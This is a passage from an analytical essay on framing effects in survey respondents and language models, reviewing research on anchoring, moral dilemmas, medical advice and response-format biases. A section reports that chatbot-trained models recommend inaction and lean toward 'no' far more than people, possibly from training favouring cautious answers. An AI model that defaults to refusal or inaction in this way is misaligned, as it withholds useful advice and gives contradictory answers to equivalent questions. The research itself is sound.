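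In the 2007 sample, the fourteen pairs had an internal consistency of 0.62, on a scale where 1 means that the pairs agree perfectly. *Robustness of Decision-Making Competence* (Parker, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues, 2018) reports 0.70 in a second sample of 214 people aged 30. People who resisted framing on some pairs therefore tended to resist it on others, but the link between any two pairs is weak. If all the pairs are equally related, an internal consistency of 0.70 implies a correlation of only about 0.14 between any two.

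The evidence that the trait lasts is weaker. Of the 30-year-olds, 146 had taken an earlier version of the test at 19, and their two scores for resistance to framing correlated at 0.17. Much of the reason for this low correlation is that the earlier test had only five pairs and mixed different kinds of framing. Its internal consistency was 0.19 in one group and 0.30 in another. With measures this unreliable, even a perfectly stable trait would produce a correlation of at most about 0.37 to 0.46. Correcting for this suggests a true correlation of very roughly 0.4 to 0.5 over eleven years, which would be respectable, but the estimate deserves little confidence because the correction is so large relative to the observed correlation.

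The score for the whole test, which also covers skills such as applying a decision rule and judging one's own knowledge, was more stable. It correlated at 0.50 across the eleven years, and at 0.33 after Parker and colleagues controlled for cognitive ability. People with higher scores at either age also tended to have less history of delinquency. Kühberger finds no consistent link between people's susceptibility to framing and their thinking styles.

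If people differ in how much wording sways them, a framing effect can't add the same amount to everyone's score, as it did in the simple version of the five-person example. The ranking can still stay the same. Ana and Ella were six points apart, so Ana would overtake Ella only if the new wording raised Ana's score by over six points more than Ella's. But Ben and Cara were one point apart, so a small difference in their sensitivity could reverse their order. Wording is most likely to change the order of people whose attitudes are already close.

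### Do survey respondents have attitudes at all?

*The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), by the political scientist Philip Converse, raised the possibility that many survey answers don't express any attitude. Converse examined interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Many of them had changed sides on major issues between interviews, with no sign that public opinion as a whole had shifted. The answers on whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business looked as if a minority had a fixed opinion and everyone else was answering at random. Converse called such answers non-attitudes.

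The answers from 1956 predicted those from 1960 about as well as they predicted those from 1958. If people had been gradually changing their minds, the longer gap should have produced more change. But someone who tosses a coin each time will give the same answer as before half the time, however long the gap.

Christopher Achen offered a different explanation in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response* (1975). He proposed that most people did have stable attitudes, but that vague questions measured them badly. Let ρ be the reliability of a question and *s* the correlation between people's true attitudes at one interview and the next. If the reliability stays the same and attitudes change at a steady rate, the expected correlations are

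*r*₁₂ = ρ*s* and *r*₁₃ = ρ*s*².

Dividing the correlation between the first and last interviews by the correlation between neighbouring interviews gives *s*, the stability of attitudes from one interview to the next. For example, if these correlations are 0.38 and 0.40, then *s* is 0.95 and ρ, the reliability of the question, is about 0.42. The question would then be a very poor measure of attitudes that are in fact very stable.

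These correlations can't settle the dispute. A population in which 40% never change their answers and 60% toss coins would also produce a correlation of 0.40 over any interval, provided the fixed opinions were evenly divided. Achen also found that the errors he estimated were only weakly related to people's education or interest in politics. If non-attitudes caused the errors, we would expect uninterested people to have much larger ones. But his method assumes that everyone has a true attitude, which Converse doubted.

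John Zaller and Stanley Feldman argued in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (1992) that most people don't have a single opinion on an issue. Instead, they hold a mixture of considerations, many of which conflict, and answer according to the ones that come to mind. Someone may think both that the poor deserve help and that taxes are too high, and a question that mentions taxes will bring the second thought to mind. On this view, a person's answers can change while their overall balance of considerations stays stable. A person with nine reasons for a policy and one against will support it under almost any wording, while a person with five on each side could support or oppose it depending on the wording.

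This theory accounts for framing and order effects better than either of the others. Random guessing and ordinary measurement error would make answers less predictable but wouldn't shift them in a particular direction. The theory also makes having an attitude a matter of degree. I find that plausible, but it is hard to test, since almost any change of answer could be due to a change in which considerations came to mind.

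Survey researchers have direct evidence that some people answer questions without having an opinion. Schuman and Presser asked people about proposed laws that few if any of them could have heard of, and 30% gave an opinion anyway. Kalton and Schuman report that offering "no opinion" as an option reduced this to 10% or less. Other researchers got similar results with an issue they had made up.

### When the ranking breaks

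Experienced survey analysts pay little attention to the exact percentage who support something. According to Kalton and Schuman, they compare groups instead, for instance by asking whether older people support it more than younger people do. They hope that a change of wording moves every group by the same amount and so cancels out of the comparison. Schuman and Presser named this assumption "form-resistant correlation". The third column of the five-person table illustrates the same idea with individuals instead of groups.

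Kalton and Schuman conclude that the assumption is often reasonable but doesn't always hold. For example, one survey asked people what they would most prefer in a job. Men were more likely than women to choose pay and advancement when people picked from a printed list, but this difference disappeared when people answered in their own words.

Another experiment used two opposite statements about crime. About 60% of people agreed that individuals were more to blame than social conditions, but only 43% disagreed that social conditions were more to blame than individuals. Some people seem to agree with a statement regardless of what it says. The choice of statement also changed the relationship between education and opinions about crime, so it affected comparisons between groups as well as the average.

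Averaging wouldn't necessarily help. If a questionnaire contains twenty statements that all blame individuals, people who tend to agree with statements will score high on all of them. Their totals will be very reliable but will partly measure how readily they agree. A better questionnaire would include as many statements pointing the other way, so that agreeing with everything produced a score in the middle.

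Framing may also affect what people say more than what they do. Kühberger describes a meta-analysis of 25 studies about food in which framing had a large effect on attitudes (*d* = 0.82) and almost none on what people intended to do (*d* = 0.05). PoliSciData summarises a meta-analysis of political framing that found medium-sized effects on attitudes and negligible effects on behaviour. These results could mean that people's behaviour reflects something steadier than their answers, or just that the attitudes people express in surveys have little to do with their behaviour. Much political framing also emphasises different facts or reasons, so the two versions aren't equivalent.

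Howard Schuman, in *Comment on David Moore's “What Single Polls and Their Marginals Tell Us (Or Not!)”*, warns against taking poll numbers as a literal picture of public opinion, and also against dismissing them as worthless on the grounds that clever wording can produce any result. The surveys on forbidding and allowing support both warnings, because the percentages moved by up to 20 points while the questions in Holleman's experiments still measured the same attitudes.

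In practice, we credit people with a disposition if their answers keep roughly the same order across wordings and help predict what else they will say or do, even if the answers aren't identical. Many human attitudes and traits pass this test, though a single question is usually a poor measure of them. Opinions about laws that nobody has heard of fail it, and we should say that people have no attitude toward those laws, even if they answered without hesitation.

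## Where models reproduce human framing effects

The case for an equal standard covers only framing effects that match those of people. *Comparing the Framing Effect in Humans and LLMs on Naturally Occurring Texts* (Lior, Naccache and Stanovsky, 2025) looks for such a match in sentences from Amazon reviews. To build their dataset, WildFrame, the researchers collected 1,000 statements, half clearly positive and half clearly negative, and had GPT-4 add a clause with the opposite sentiment to each. To illustrate, they add "although I lost all my friends on the way" to "I won the highest prize". Five crowd workers and eleven models then judged whether each expanded statement was positive or negative overall.

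The models tended to side with the added clause on the same statements as people did. In the January 2026 version of the paper, the correlation between model and human judgements was lowest for GPT-3.5 (0.52) and GPT-4o (0.57). The newer GPT-5-mini reached 0.61, about level with some small open models. A correlation of 0.61 accounts for 37% of the variation in people's judgements. Even a model that imitated people perfectly would score below 1, because five votes are a noisy measure of what people in general think.

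People and every model except GPT-4o also changed their judgments more when GPT-4 added a positive clause to a negative statement than when it added a negative clause to a positive one. Lior and colleagues point out that psychologists had already found that positive framing affects people more than negative framing. But GPT-4 may have been better at writing positive clauses than negative ones, in which case any competent reader would show the same asymmetry.

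A match like this would mean little if the crowd workers had asked a chatbot for their answers, so the researchers had eight graduate students label some of the statements without access to a chatbot. All but one of the crowd workers agreed with other people more than the students did, so there is little sign of widespread cheating.

WildFrame doesn't test framing invariance in the strict sense, because its added clauses introduce new facts. Losing all one's friends adds information to a sentence about a prize, so it is reasonable to judge the longer sentence differently. In a stricter test, Gemini 2.5 Flash reworded the added clauses while keeping their facts, and the models gave the same positive or negative label in just over 70% of cases. People never saw the reworded versions, so we don't know whether they would have been more consistent.

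### Risky choices in new scenarios

In *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, Payne (2025) tested prospect theory on five models, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, using scenarios he wrote. Each scenario offered a choice between a sure gain of half a point, a 50% chance of one point and a 25% chance of two points, so all three options were worth the same on average. One version of each scenario stressed what the model could gain, and the other stressed what it could lose. Prospect theory predicts more safe choices in the gain version.

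| Scenario | Safe choices, gain version | Safe choices, loss version |
|---|---|---|
| Championship game | 89% | 8% |
| Border dispute | 68% | 25% |
| Maritime crisis | 55% | 24% |
| Business merger | 62% | 66% |
| Trade dispute | 82% | 88% |
| Career change | 42% | 87% |

Payne's abstract reports far larger framing effects in military scenarios than in civilian ones, but his figures don't support this. The largest effect was in sport, and the effect in the career scenario was about as large as the one in the border dispute, but in the opposite direction. Results were more consistent across the two military confrontations, where all five models took more risks in the loss version of each.

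The championship result is also weaker evidence of a framing effect than it looks, because the two versions describe different situations. In the gain version the game is tied with two minutes left, and in the loss version the team is 15 points behind. A coach whose team is that far behind has a good reason to gamble, and GPT-4o gave that reason. The military versions are closer to equivalent, because both describe the same occupied territory. The models' gaps on those versions were about 30 and 42 percentage points, larger than the 22 typical of people on the disease problem. But Payne tested no people on his scenarios, so we can't say whether people would show gaps of the same size.

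### Anchoring

In *Do Large Language Models Show Decision Heuristics Similar to Humans?*, Suri, Slater and colleagues (2023) compared anchoring in people and in ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. They asked ChatGPT to think of a random number, say whether John, a bartender in Memphis, owned more or fewer books than that, and estimate how many he owned. ChatGPT's estimates averaged 21 when the number was between 10 and 20, and 106 when it was between 100 and 200. Sixty people who did the same task averaged 22.5 and 80.5.

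ChatGPT's gap was 27 books wider than the human one, with a standard error of about 14, so we can't tell from this study whether ChatGPT matched the human effect or exaggerated it. An important strength of the design is that respondents chose the number themselves and knew it was random, so neither they nor ChatGPT had a good reason to treat it as information about John.

In other studies, models reproduce the direction of human anchoring better than its form. People usually move part of the way toward an anchor, but *Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases* (2022) found that GPT-3 simply repeated it in 67% of cases. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) found a median shift of 7 percentage points in six small models, compared with 20 in the 1974 wheel-of-fortune experiment. It warns against reading much into the difference, because the human figure comes from a single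 question.

*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) found no anchoring when gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, answered general-knowledge questions. When the questions concerned invented quantities, the model's estimates almost equalled the anchor, whereas people typically move about halfway towards it. Bose notes that relying on the anchor may be sensible when the prompt contains no other information. A fairer comparison would use quantities that the model partly knows, as people partly know the population of Chicago.

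### The same tasks in three languages

A model can reproduce one human error and avoid another. *Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models* (Grander, Mosub and Kordova, 2026) compares 169 people with GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on three reasoning tasks in English, Hebrew and Russian, none of which tests framing. Asked in English whether "yes" or "no" is the more common word, 28% of people correctly chose "no", and the models did so between 3% and 34% of the time. Another task asked which airline passengers' documents an agent should check to enforce a passport rule. In English, 19% of people answered correctly, while each model did so at least 84% of the time.

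The passport task also tests invariance, because the correct answer is the same in every language. GPT-4o was right in 84% of runs in English, 88% in Hebrew and only 45% in Russian, although the researchers had checked the translations by translating them back. Claude and Gemini stayed above 94% in all three languages, so GPT-4o's drop in Russian was avoidable. The drop also doesn't reproduce a human pattern, since people did best in Russian, at 49%, although different people answered in each language and the groups may have differed in other ways.

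### Why would a model match people?

A model could show the same framing effects as people because it is repeating the results of a familiar experiment, because it has learned from ordinary text what a choice of words usually implies, or because it processes choices in a similar way, for instance by valuing outcomes as gains and losses from a reference point.

Early studies had trouble ruling out that models were repeating answers from their training data. In *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, Binz and Schulz (2022) gave GPT-3 twelve psychological problems, and every answer was either correct or a mistake that people commonly make. But many of the problems were famous, and small changes to them led to large errors. GPT-3 solved a well-known card puzzle that most people get wrong, then failed it when the researchers listed the same four cards in a different order. Suri and colleagues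 found that ChatGPT made the usual human mistake on a classic probability problem, but it answered correctly the day after one of them described the mistake on social media. They wrote new problems instead, and both ChatGPT and people still rated an item as more effective when it was described positively.

Studies now routinely test models on newly written problems. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues generated 30,000 tests from 200 management scenarios and found each of 30 biases, including framing and anchoring, in at least some of 20 models. The models can't have memorised answers to tests that didn't exist when they were trained, but they could have learned that people gamble when they face losses and applied that pattern to new cases.

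In Bose's framing experiment, when the prompt presented the disease problem as a routine task, gpt-oss-120B almost always chose the sure option under both wordings, with a gap of 2 points between them. When the prompt said that this was a framing study, the gap was 62 points on the disease problem and 79 points in an invented logistics scenario. If the model had been reproducing the published percentages, the gap should have been larger on the disease problem, which is famous. It seems instead to have been producing the kind of result a framing experiment is expected to find, though Bose tested only one scenario of each kind.

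WildFrame's results are hard to explain as models acting out an experiment, because an Amazon review has no textbook result to copy. The models had to work out how much a complaint about price should count against "I love it", which they could have learned from reading other reviews. Ordinary wording can also have subtler implications. Holmes and colleagues describe an experiment in which people who read statements such as "Girls are just as good as boys at math" were more likely than those who read a version with the sexes swapped to say that boys have more natural ability, presumably because the sentence treats boys as the standard. A model that learns how people use such comparisons could pick up the same implication without sharing any human process for making choices. Flusberg and Holmes (2024), in *Linguistic Framing in Large Language Models*, tested a range of these effects on models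 and found that some replicated and others didn't.

Payne also argues that the effects come from language. When he replaced his stories with mathematical notation, GPT-4o and o3 called the options equally good in 396 of 400 answers. When he made them choose, they took the sure option every time, for losses as well as gains, contrary to prospect theory. But in the worked answers Payne quotes, the models treat value as proportional to points, which makes options with the same average equally good by definition. The result shows that the models can do this calculation, but it shows little about how they would weigh gains and losses that mattered.

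There is less evidence that models process framed choices the way humans do. Binz and Schulz tested GPT-3 for six biases from the original work on prospect theory, and it showed three: a framing effect, a preference for certainty and too much weight on small probabilities. If GPT-3 made choices the way the theory says people do, it is odd that it showed only half of the biases. Behaviour alone may never settle this, since a model that learned from human text could have acquired a human-like process along with the words. Researchers would need to look inside the model for something that acts like a reference point and check whether changing it changes the model's choices.

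### Before and after instruction training

Another way to look for the source of a match is to compare a model before and after instruction training, which teaches a text predictor to follow requests. Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023) found in *Instructed to Bias* that three human biases were stronger in models that had received this training, including belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. The source therefore appeared to be the instruction examples, many of which people wrote.

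In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) tested whether models' biases come from their instruction data. They took two models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, trained each on the instruction data normally used for the other, and measured 32 biases. Models that shared a base model had more similar biases than models that shared instruction data, which suggests that instruction data is not the main source. The grouping by base model was loose, scoring 0.10 on a scale from −1 to 1, but grouping by instruction data scored only 0.03. The researchers found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had trained.

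The results suggest that, in these small and old models, most of the pattern comes from the original training on text and that instruction training brings it out. They don't show whether the models are repeating published findings or have learned what different wordings imply, because the original text contains both psychology papers and ordinary conversation. But they make it less likely that models shift as people do only because companies trained them to please human raters.

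### What a match is worth

In Suri and colleagues' study, a random number swayed the estimates of both ChatGPT and 60 people. On the equal view, someone who thinks the people had beliefs can't deny that ChatGPT had any just because of this shift. A defender of the stricter view can reply that we would see the same shift if ChatGPT were only imitating people, so it is poor evidence that ChatGPT had beliefs. But if we should expect the shift whether or not ChatGPT had beliefs, it is also poor evidence that ChatGPT had none.

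A model that matches human framing effects is useful for simulating survey respondents whatever the reason for the match, but the reason affects how far to trust its next result. A model that has learned what words imply may respond to a new leaflet as people would. One that recognises famous experiments will do well on problems psychologists have already studied but could fail on the leaflet.

A human-like average also doesn't show whether the model judges individual cases consistently. When Lior and colleagues had Gemini write new clauses containing different information, the models changed about 55% of their individual judgements, yet positive clauses still had the larger effect overall. The new information probably justified many of those changes, but the steady average would have hidden them whether or not they were justified. In Bose's experiment, the 62-point gap depended on the instructions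 as well as the wording of the problem. Adding one sentence describing the model as sceptical and independent-minded turned it into a 32-point gap in the opposite direction.

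## Where models exaggerate human effects or show effects people lack

Models often respond to a change of wording much more strongly than people do, and sometimes they respond to changes that barely affect people. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) found both patterns in their research on moral dilemmas, *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*. The first pattern is a difference of degree, but the second suggests a different cause, often the response format, and isn't excused by holding models to the same standard as people.

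### A stronger preference for inaction

In their first study, Cheung and colleagues gave 22 dilemmas to a representative sample of 285 Americans and to four models that are now old: GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. The models had to advise someone or answer as a person would. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*, reports that 13 of the dilemmas set a moral rule against the best overall result, such as whether to allow medically assisted suicide. The other nine were collective action problems that set self-interest against the greater good, such as whether to save water during a drought.

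In the moral dilemmas, the models usually recommended doing nothing, and did so more often than people did. Psychologists call this preference omission bias, and people have it too. The models showed it whether or not acting would break a moral rule, so strict rule-following doesn't explain it.

The models showed the same preference in collective action problems. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required them to act. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time on average when it meant doing nothing. This is what we would expect if the models leaned toward both altruism and inaction, since the two tendencies would cancel out when altruism required action and add up when it didn't.

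Omission bias is not strictly a framing effect, because acting and not acting are different situations even when they do equal good. For example, staying in a useful job may do as much good as leaving a comfortable job to take the useful one. Many people also think that causing harm is worse than allowing it. A model that strongly prefers inaction may therefore have a stronger form of a disposition that most people share. This may make it a bad adviser, but it isn't evidence that the model lacks dispositions.

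### Saying "no" to both questions

The second study, with 474 people, compared logically equivalent versions of the same dilemma. In an example from 404 Media, you are on an important call when your roommate has a serious problem. The question in one version is whether you leave the call to help, and in the other it is whether you stay on the call rather than help. Someone who answers "no" to both contradicts themselves.

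To measure this, let *p*₁ be the share of answers in favour of leaving when "yes" means leave, and *p*₂ the share in favour of leaving when "no" means leave. Then

pull toward "no" = *p*₂ − *p*₁.

Suppose a model answers "yes" in 40% of runs when asked whether to leave and in 30% when asked whether to stay. Its answers favour leaving 40% of the time under the first question and 70% under the second, so the pull toward "no" is 30 points.

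Cheung and colleagues call this the yes-no bias. Most of the models showed it, but people did not. GPT-4o was an exception in an earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*. A third study, with 491 people, used everyday dilemmas adapted from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they have behaved badly. Responses to the two ways of asking differed by an average of 4.6 percentage points in people and by between 9.8 and 33.7 points in the four models.

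The human gap is small but not zero. The least affected model's gap was about twice as large, which could be a difference of degree, while the most affected model's was seven times as large. A small average can also hide larger effects in individuals. If half of the participants leaned toward "yes" by 20 points and the other half toward "no" by 20 points, the average gap would be zero even though everyone had a strong bias. The evidence therefore shows only that people have little yes-no bias on average.

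The bias is a serious fault in an adviser, whatever its size in people, because a user who asks "Should I stay?" can get the opposite advice from one who asks "Should I go?". It is less clear what the bias shows about a model's moral views, because Huang (2026), in *The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording*, later traced it mainly to the word "no" and its position on the page rather than to the judgement it expresses.

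### Did chatbot training cause these biases?

In their fourth study, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1. One had only learned to predict text, another had further training as a chatbot, and a third, called Centaur, had further training on data from psychology experiments. Only the chatbot showed strong omission and yes-no biases. Maier told Dolan that efforts to make the model behave well as a chatbot had caused these biases.

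Centaur is a useful comparison because it shows that further training doesn't always produce these biases. A plausible explanation for the biases is that people who rate a chatbot's answers prefer cautious ones, so the model learns to advise against things in general. But the comparison covers only one family of models, and it doesn't identify which part of the chatbot training was responsible. A text predictor could also show no bias because its answers hardly depended on the dilemma, and so hardly depended on the wording either. The result is convincing only if the text predictor otherwise responded sensibly to the dilemmas.

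By contrast, the experiments that swapped instruction data between OLMo and T5 suggested that human-like biases come mainly from the original training on text. The two results are compatible because they concern different models and mostly different biases, and a tendency to say "no" that people barely show is unlikely to come from imitating people. The omission bias is harder to explain this way, since people do have it and the text predictor apparently did not have it strongly.

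### Medical recommendations

Wang and Redelmeier (2024), in *Cognitive biases and artificial intelligence*, tested GPT-4 for ten biases in medical recommendations. For each bias, they wrote two versions of a short clinical case and told the model to answer as each of 500 clinicians, who differed in specialty, experience, gender and place of work. Petrova (2025), in *Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning*, reports that GPT-4 showed nine of the ten biases, often more strongly than doctors.

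| Bias | What changed | GPT-4's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | Survival or mortality rates for lung cancer surgery | 75% or 12% recommended surgery |
| Primacy | Coughing up blood or a history of lung disease came first | 100% or 26% mentioned a clot in the lung |
| Hindsight | The patient did badly or well | 85% or 0% called the treatment inappropriate |
| Base-rate neglect | The disease was common or rare | 94% or 93% calculated its probability correctly |

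GPT-4's framing gap was 63 points, in the same direction as the gap among physicians in earlier research on a similar case, but nearly twice as large as their 34 points. The model did not exaggerate every human bias, however. In the last row, it avoided a mistake that doctors often make, ignoring how common a disease is when interpreting a test.

Wang and Redelmeier also tested Gemini 1.0 Pro, which showed no framing effect on the surgery question. Some of its other biases were the opposite of the human ones. For example, when a case included pressure to order a test, Gemini became less likely to order one. Both models are old, and newer ones may behave differently, but the contrast between them is a good reason not to generalise from one model to all.

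The comparison with doctors is weaker than the one in Cheung and colleagues' research, because the doctors' figures come from other studies. The sample of 500 clinicians is also less varied than it sounds, because the same model wrote all the answers and the clinicians' characteristics made no significant difference to how biased those answers were.

### New labels for the same dilemma

Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, ran the relabelling experiment in which many of a model's moral preferences reversed. They repeated an earlier study in which the model chooses who survives when a self-driving car's brakes fail.

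When Oh and Demberg changed the labels to "(A)" and "(B)", one small model, Llama 2 7B, almost always chose "(B)" or gave no valid answer. A model that ignores the content of the options should show no moral preferences, yet the analysis still found strong ones. Oh and Demberg therefore checked the earlier study's scenarios and found them unbalanced. Among those that varied the number of people, choosing "Case 1" saved the larger group about 75% of the time, so a model that always chose Case 1 would have seemed to care about saving lives. It would also have seemed to prefer pets to humans, because choosing Case 1 usually saved the pets.

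Llama 2 7B appeared to value human lives under one label and pets under another because the letters made it favour the second option. This was largely a response-format effect, but the unbalanced scenarios made it look like a change of moral outlook.

They then balanced the scenarios and tried 16 versions of the prompt, varying the labels, the order of the options, the punctuation and other details. Llama 3.1 70B, the largest model in this test, changed 19.8% of its answers when only the labels changed from cases to letters. It gave the same answer to all 16 versions in 12.6% of scenarios. Some of these changes will have been sampling noise, because the temperature was 0.6.

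This model was far more consistent about some values than others. In a further test, Oh and Demberg used scenarios that differed in only one respect and counted how often the answers to three versions of the prompt were not all the same. If the model had tossed a coin each time, this would have happened in 75% of cases, since three coins land the same way only a quarter of the time. The average rates were:

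- 16% when the choice was between humans and pets;
- 22% when it was between more and fewer people;
- 45% when it was between people of higher and lower social status;
- 70% when it was between men and women.

These figures suggest that Llama 3.1 70B had a fairly stable preference for saving humans and larger groups, and hardly any preference between men and women. Oh and Demberg conclude that the models can't reason reliably about moral dilemmas. But a person who thinks sex is irrelevant to who should survive would also have to choose arbitrarily if forced to pick, and their inconsistency on that question wouldn't be evidence that they generally can't reason about morality.

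To check whether the models understood the task, Oh and Demberg gave them an easy choice between killing people and sparing them. Llama 3.1 70B spared them 99% of the time on average when the options were labelled as cases and 94% when they were labelled with letters. The smaller Llama 2 7B fell from 90% to 51%, about what guessing would produce, so the letters interfered with its ability to answer at all.

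Oh and Demberg write that such small changes would not substantially affect people's values and opinions, but they did not test any people. Few people would probably let someone die because a letter changed. It is less obvious that people would answer consistently across 16 versions of a choice between strangers who differ only in fitness or age.

### A tendency to agree, or to say "no"?

Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, expected models to show acquiescence bias, the human tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content. This bias shifts people's survey answers by an estimated 10%. Braun gave five models classification questions about legal texts in English, German and Polish. A neutral version asked the model to choose between two named answers, such as "valid" and "void". Other versions asked whether the model agreed or disagreed that the first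 answer was correct.

Braun's counts for English don't support his report that the models tended to answer "no" whether "no" meant agreement or disagreement. He reports no clear pattern for German or Polish. When asked in English whether it disagreed, GPT-4o said "no" 1,476 times. Braun calls this an increase because GPT-4o had chosen the second answer 1,265 times in the neutral version. But "no, I don't disagree" corresponds to the first answer, which GPT-4o had chosen 2,129 times, so it said "no" less often than expected from its neutral answers.

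The "agree" and "disagree" questions test this more directly. Someone who answers consistently says "no" to exactly one question in each pair, so over 3,394 pairs they say "no" 3,394 times.

| Model | "No" to "Do you agree?" | "No" to "Do you disagree?" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,115 | 1,390 | 2,505 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 1,978 | 734 | 2,712 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 837 | 1,605 | 2,442 |
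| Llama 3.3 70B | 2,105 | 269 | 2,374 |
| GPT-4o | 1,977 | 1,476 | 3,453 |

GPT-4o's total is very close to a consistent respondent's, though it could still have given contradictory answers on many individual questions. The other four models answered "no" too rarely, so they leaned toward "yes" on these questions.

In English, all five models chose the first answer less often in both the "agree" and "disagree" versions than in the neutral one. They may have tended to reject whatever classification the question proposed, or they may have favoured the first answer in the neutral version because it came first. Either way, Braun's experiment shows that the form of the question mattered, but it is poor support for a general tendency to say "no". Cheung and colleagues based their finding of a yes-no bias on their own comparisons, so it doesn't depend on Braun's result.

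### Typos and survey questions

In *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023) looked for known human survey effects in models. They modified questions from Pew, an American polling organisation, and collected 50 answers to each version from nine models of the GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 generation. They tested five changes that shift people's answers in a known direction, including reordering the options and swapping "forbid" and "allow". They also added typos and scrambled letters, which they expected not to affect people's answers.

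No model followed the human pattern on all five changes. Some answers shifted significantly in the opposite direction, and every model reacted to typos or scrambled letters. Llama 2 70B was the most human-like, but typos or scrambling still affected its answers on three of the five sets of questions. People with firm opinions are usually harder to sway with wording, but in seven of the nine models, answers that were more definite at first shifted no less than others.

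Chatbot training generally made the Llama 2 models less sensitive to changes that sway people and more sensitive to misspellings. Where both the original and chat versions reacted to misspellings, the effect was on average 81% larger in the chat versions. Both changes made the models less human-like, although a survey company might welcome the first, while the second is a drawback for users who misspell words.

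Scrambled words might affect a model in a way they don't affect people, because a misspelled word usually becomes a different set of tokens. But the claim that people are immune needs better evidence. Tjuatja and colleagues did not give the scrambled questions to human respondents. They rely on research showing that people can still recognise words with scrambled letters, but someone who can read a badly garbled question may still answer it more carelessly.

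Braun also criticises the study's test for acquiescence, which added phrases such as "wouldn't you agree". These phrases can make it unclear what "yes" means. That may explain some of the inconsistent results, but not the results with typos.

### One model is not a population

Percentages can make a model look far more sensitive to wording than people are, even when wording influences both equally. This is because a human sample contains many people with different views, while repeated answers from one model are more like those of a single person who forgets each question before hearing it again.

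Imagine a scale of willingness to act, on which anyone above zero says "yes". Measure it in units of how much people differ from one another, so that the standard deviation in the population is 1. If positions are normally distributed, the share who say "yes" is

P(yes) = Φ(*μ* / √(*b*² + *e*²)),

where *μ* is the average position, *b* is the spread between respondents, *e* is the noise in a single respondent's answers, and Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a share of the normal curve. For repeated answers from one model, *b* is zero, because there is only one respondent.

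Suppose a new wording moves every respondent up by 0.5, and that *e* is 0.15 for people and models alike.

| Respondent | Position before and after | "Yes" before | "Yes" after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied population | Average of 0, then 0.5 | 50% | 69% |
| Model near a tie | −0.25, then 0.25 | 5% | 95% |
| Model firmly against | −1.5, then −1 | 0% | 0% |

The wording has the same influence in every row, but the gap is 19 points for the population, 90 for the first model and zero for the second. The first model is near a tie, so a small push changes which answer it favors. It is also decisive, meaning that noise rarely changes its answer. Many people in the population are equally decisive. About 19% of them start just below zero and end just above it, and most of those switch their answers as thoroughly as the first model does.

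The same problem can make a model seem to reproduce a human framing effect when it is much less sensitive to wording than a typical person. If the first model started at zero, a shift of only 0.075 would take it from 50% to 69%. Its percentages would match the population's, even though the wording had moved it less than a sixth as far.

Real models can give nearly the same answer every time they are asked a question. In *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, researchers asked each model the same runaway-trolley question 1,000 times. OpenAI's o1-mini answered "yes" 99.2% of the time, and GPT-4o did so 41.5% of the time. Huang found that repeated answers to the same wording were nearly unanimous, and that changing the wording split a model's answers most when the model was close to a tie.

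This means the medical results don't show whether GPT-4 was more sensitive to wording than doctors were. By the formula above, GPT-4's move from 12% to 75% is a shift of about 1.85 times the spread of its own answers. A 34-point gap among doctors requires a shift of at least 0.88 times the spread of their opinions about the surgery. If the doctors' spread was more than about twice GPT-4's, the wording moved the doctors further. Nobody has measured both spreads on the same scale.

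Using many dilemmas reduces the problem. If a model's positions vary as much across dilemmas as people's positions do on a single one, its average gap will also be about 19 points. Cheung and colleagues' comparison is therefore stronger than one based on a single medical case. It could still mislead if more of their dilemmas happened to be near-ties for the models than for people.

### What a fair comparison would need

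A fair comparison would measure people and models in the same way. Researchers could give each person two equivalent versions of each of 40 dilemmas, some weeks apart, and count the pairs of answers that contradict each other. Each model would answer every version once, in a new conversation each time. Suppose a model contradicts itself on 12 pairs, while the median person does so on six and one person in ten on 13 or more. The model would then be less consistent than most people but still within the normal human range.

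People and the model would also need to answer some dilemmas twice with identical wording. If people contradicted themselves on five pairs even when the wording stayed the same, and the model on none, then framing would explain nearly all of the model's contradictions and noise would explain most of the people's. Ratings on a scale would help too, because they show how close each respondent is to a tie between the options.

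Researchers should vary the labels, the order of the options and the meaning of "yes" independently, for people as well as for models. Otherwise a model that tends to choose the letter B could seem to have an unusual moral view, and researchers couldn't tell whether people have the same tendency. They should vary misspellings in the same way.

Finally, each model counts as one respondent, however many times it is run. A thousand more runs of GPT-4o would give a more precise estimate of how GPT-4o responds to those prompts, but a claim about language models in general requires testing many models. These should preferably come from several companies, since models with similar training may respond in similar ways.

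## Where models show little framing effect, and when that is real robustness

Some models give nearly the same answers however researchers word the question. This may be because wording has little influence on them, but a model can also look robust because the question was too easy or because two biases cancelled out.

### Biases that came and went

In *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*, Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023) gave ten OpenAI models and 455 people puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In one, a colony of bats doubles in size every day and fills a cave in 60 days. When was the cave half full? The tempting answer is 30 days, but the correct answer is 59. The researchers wrote 150 new puzzles of this sort to avoid testing memory.

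| Respondent | Tempting wrong answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| People | 55% | 38% |
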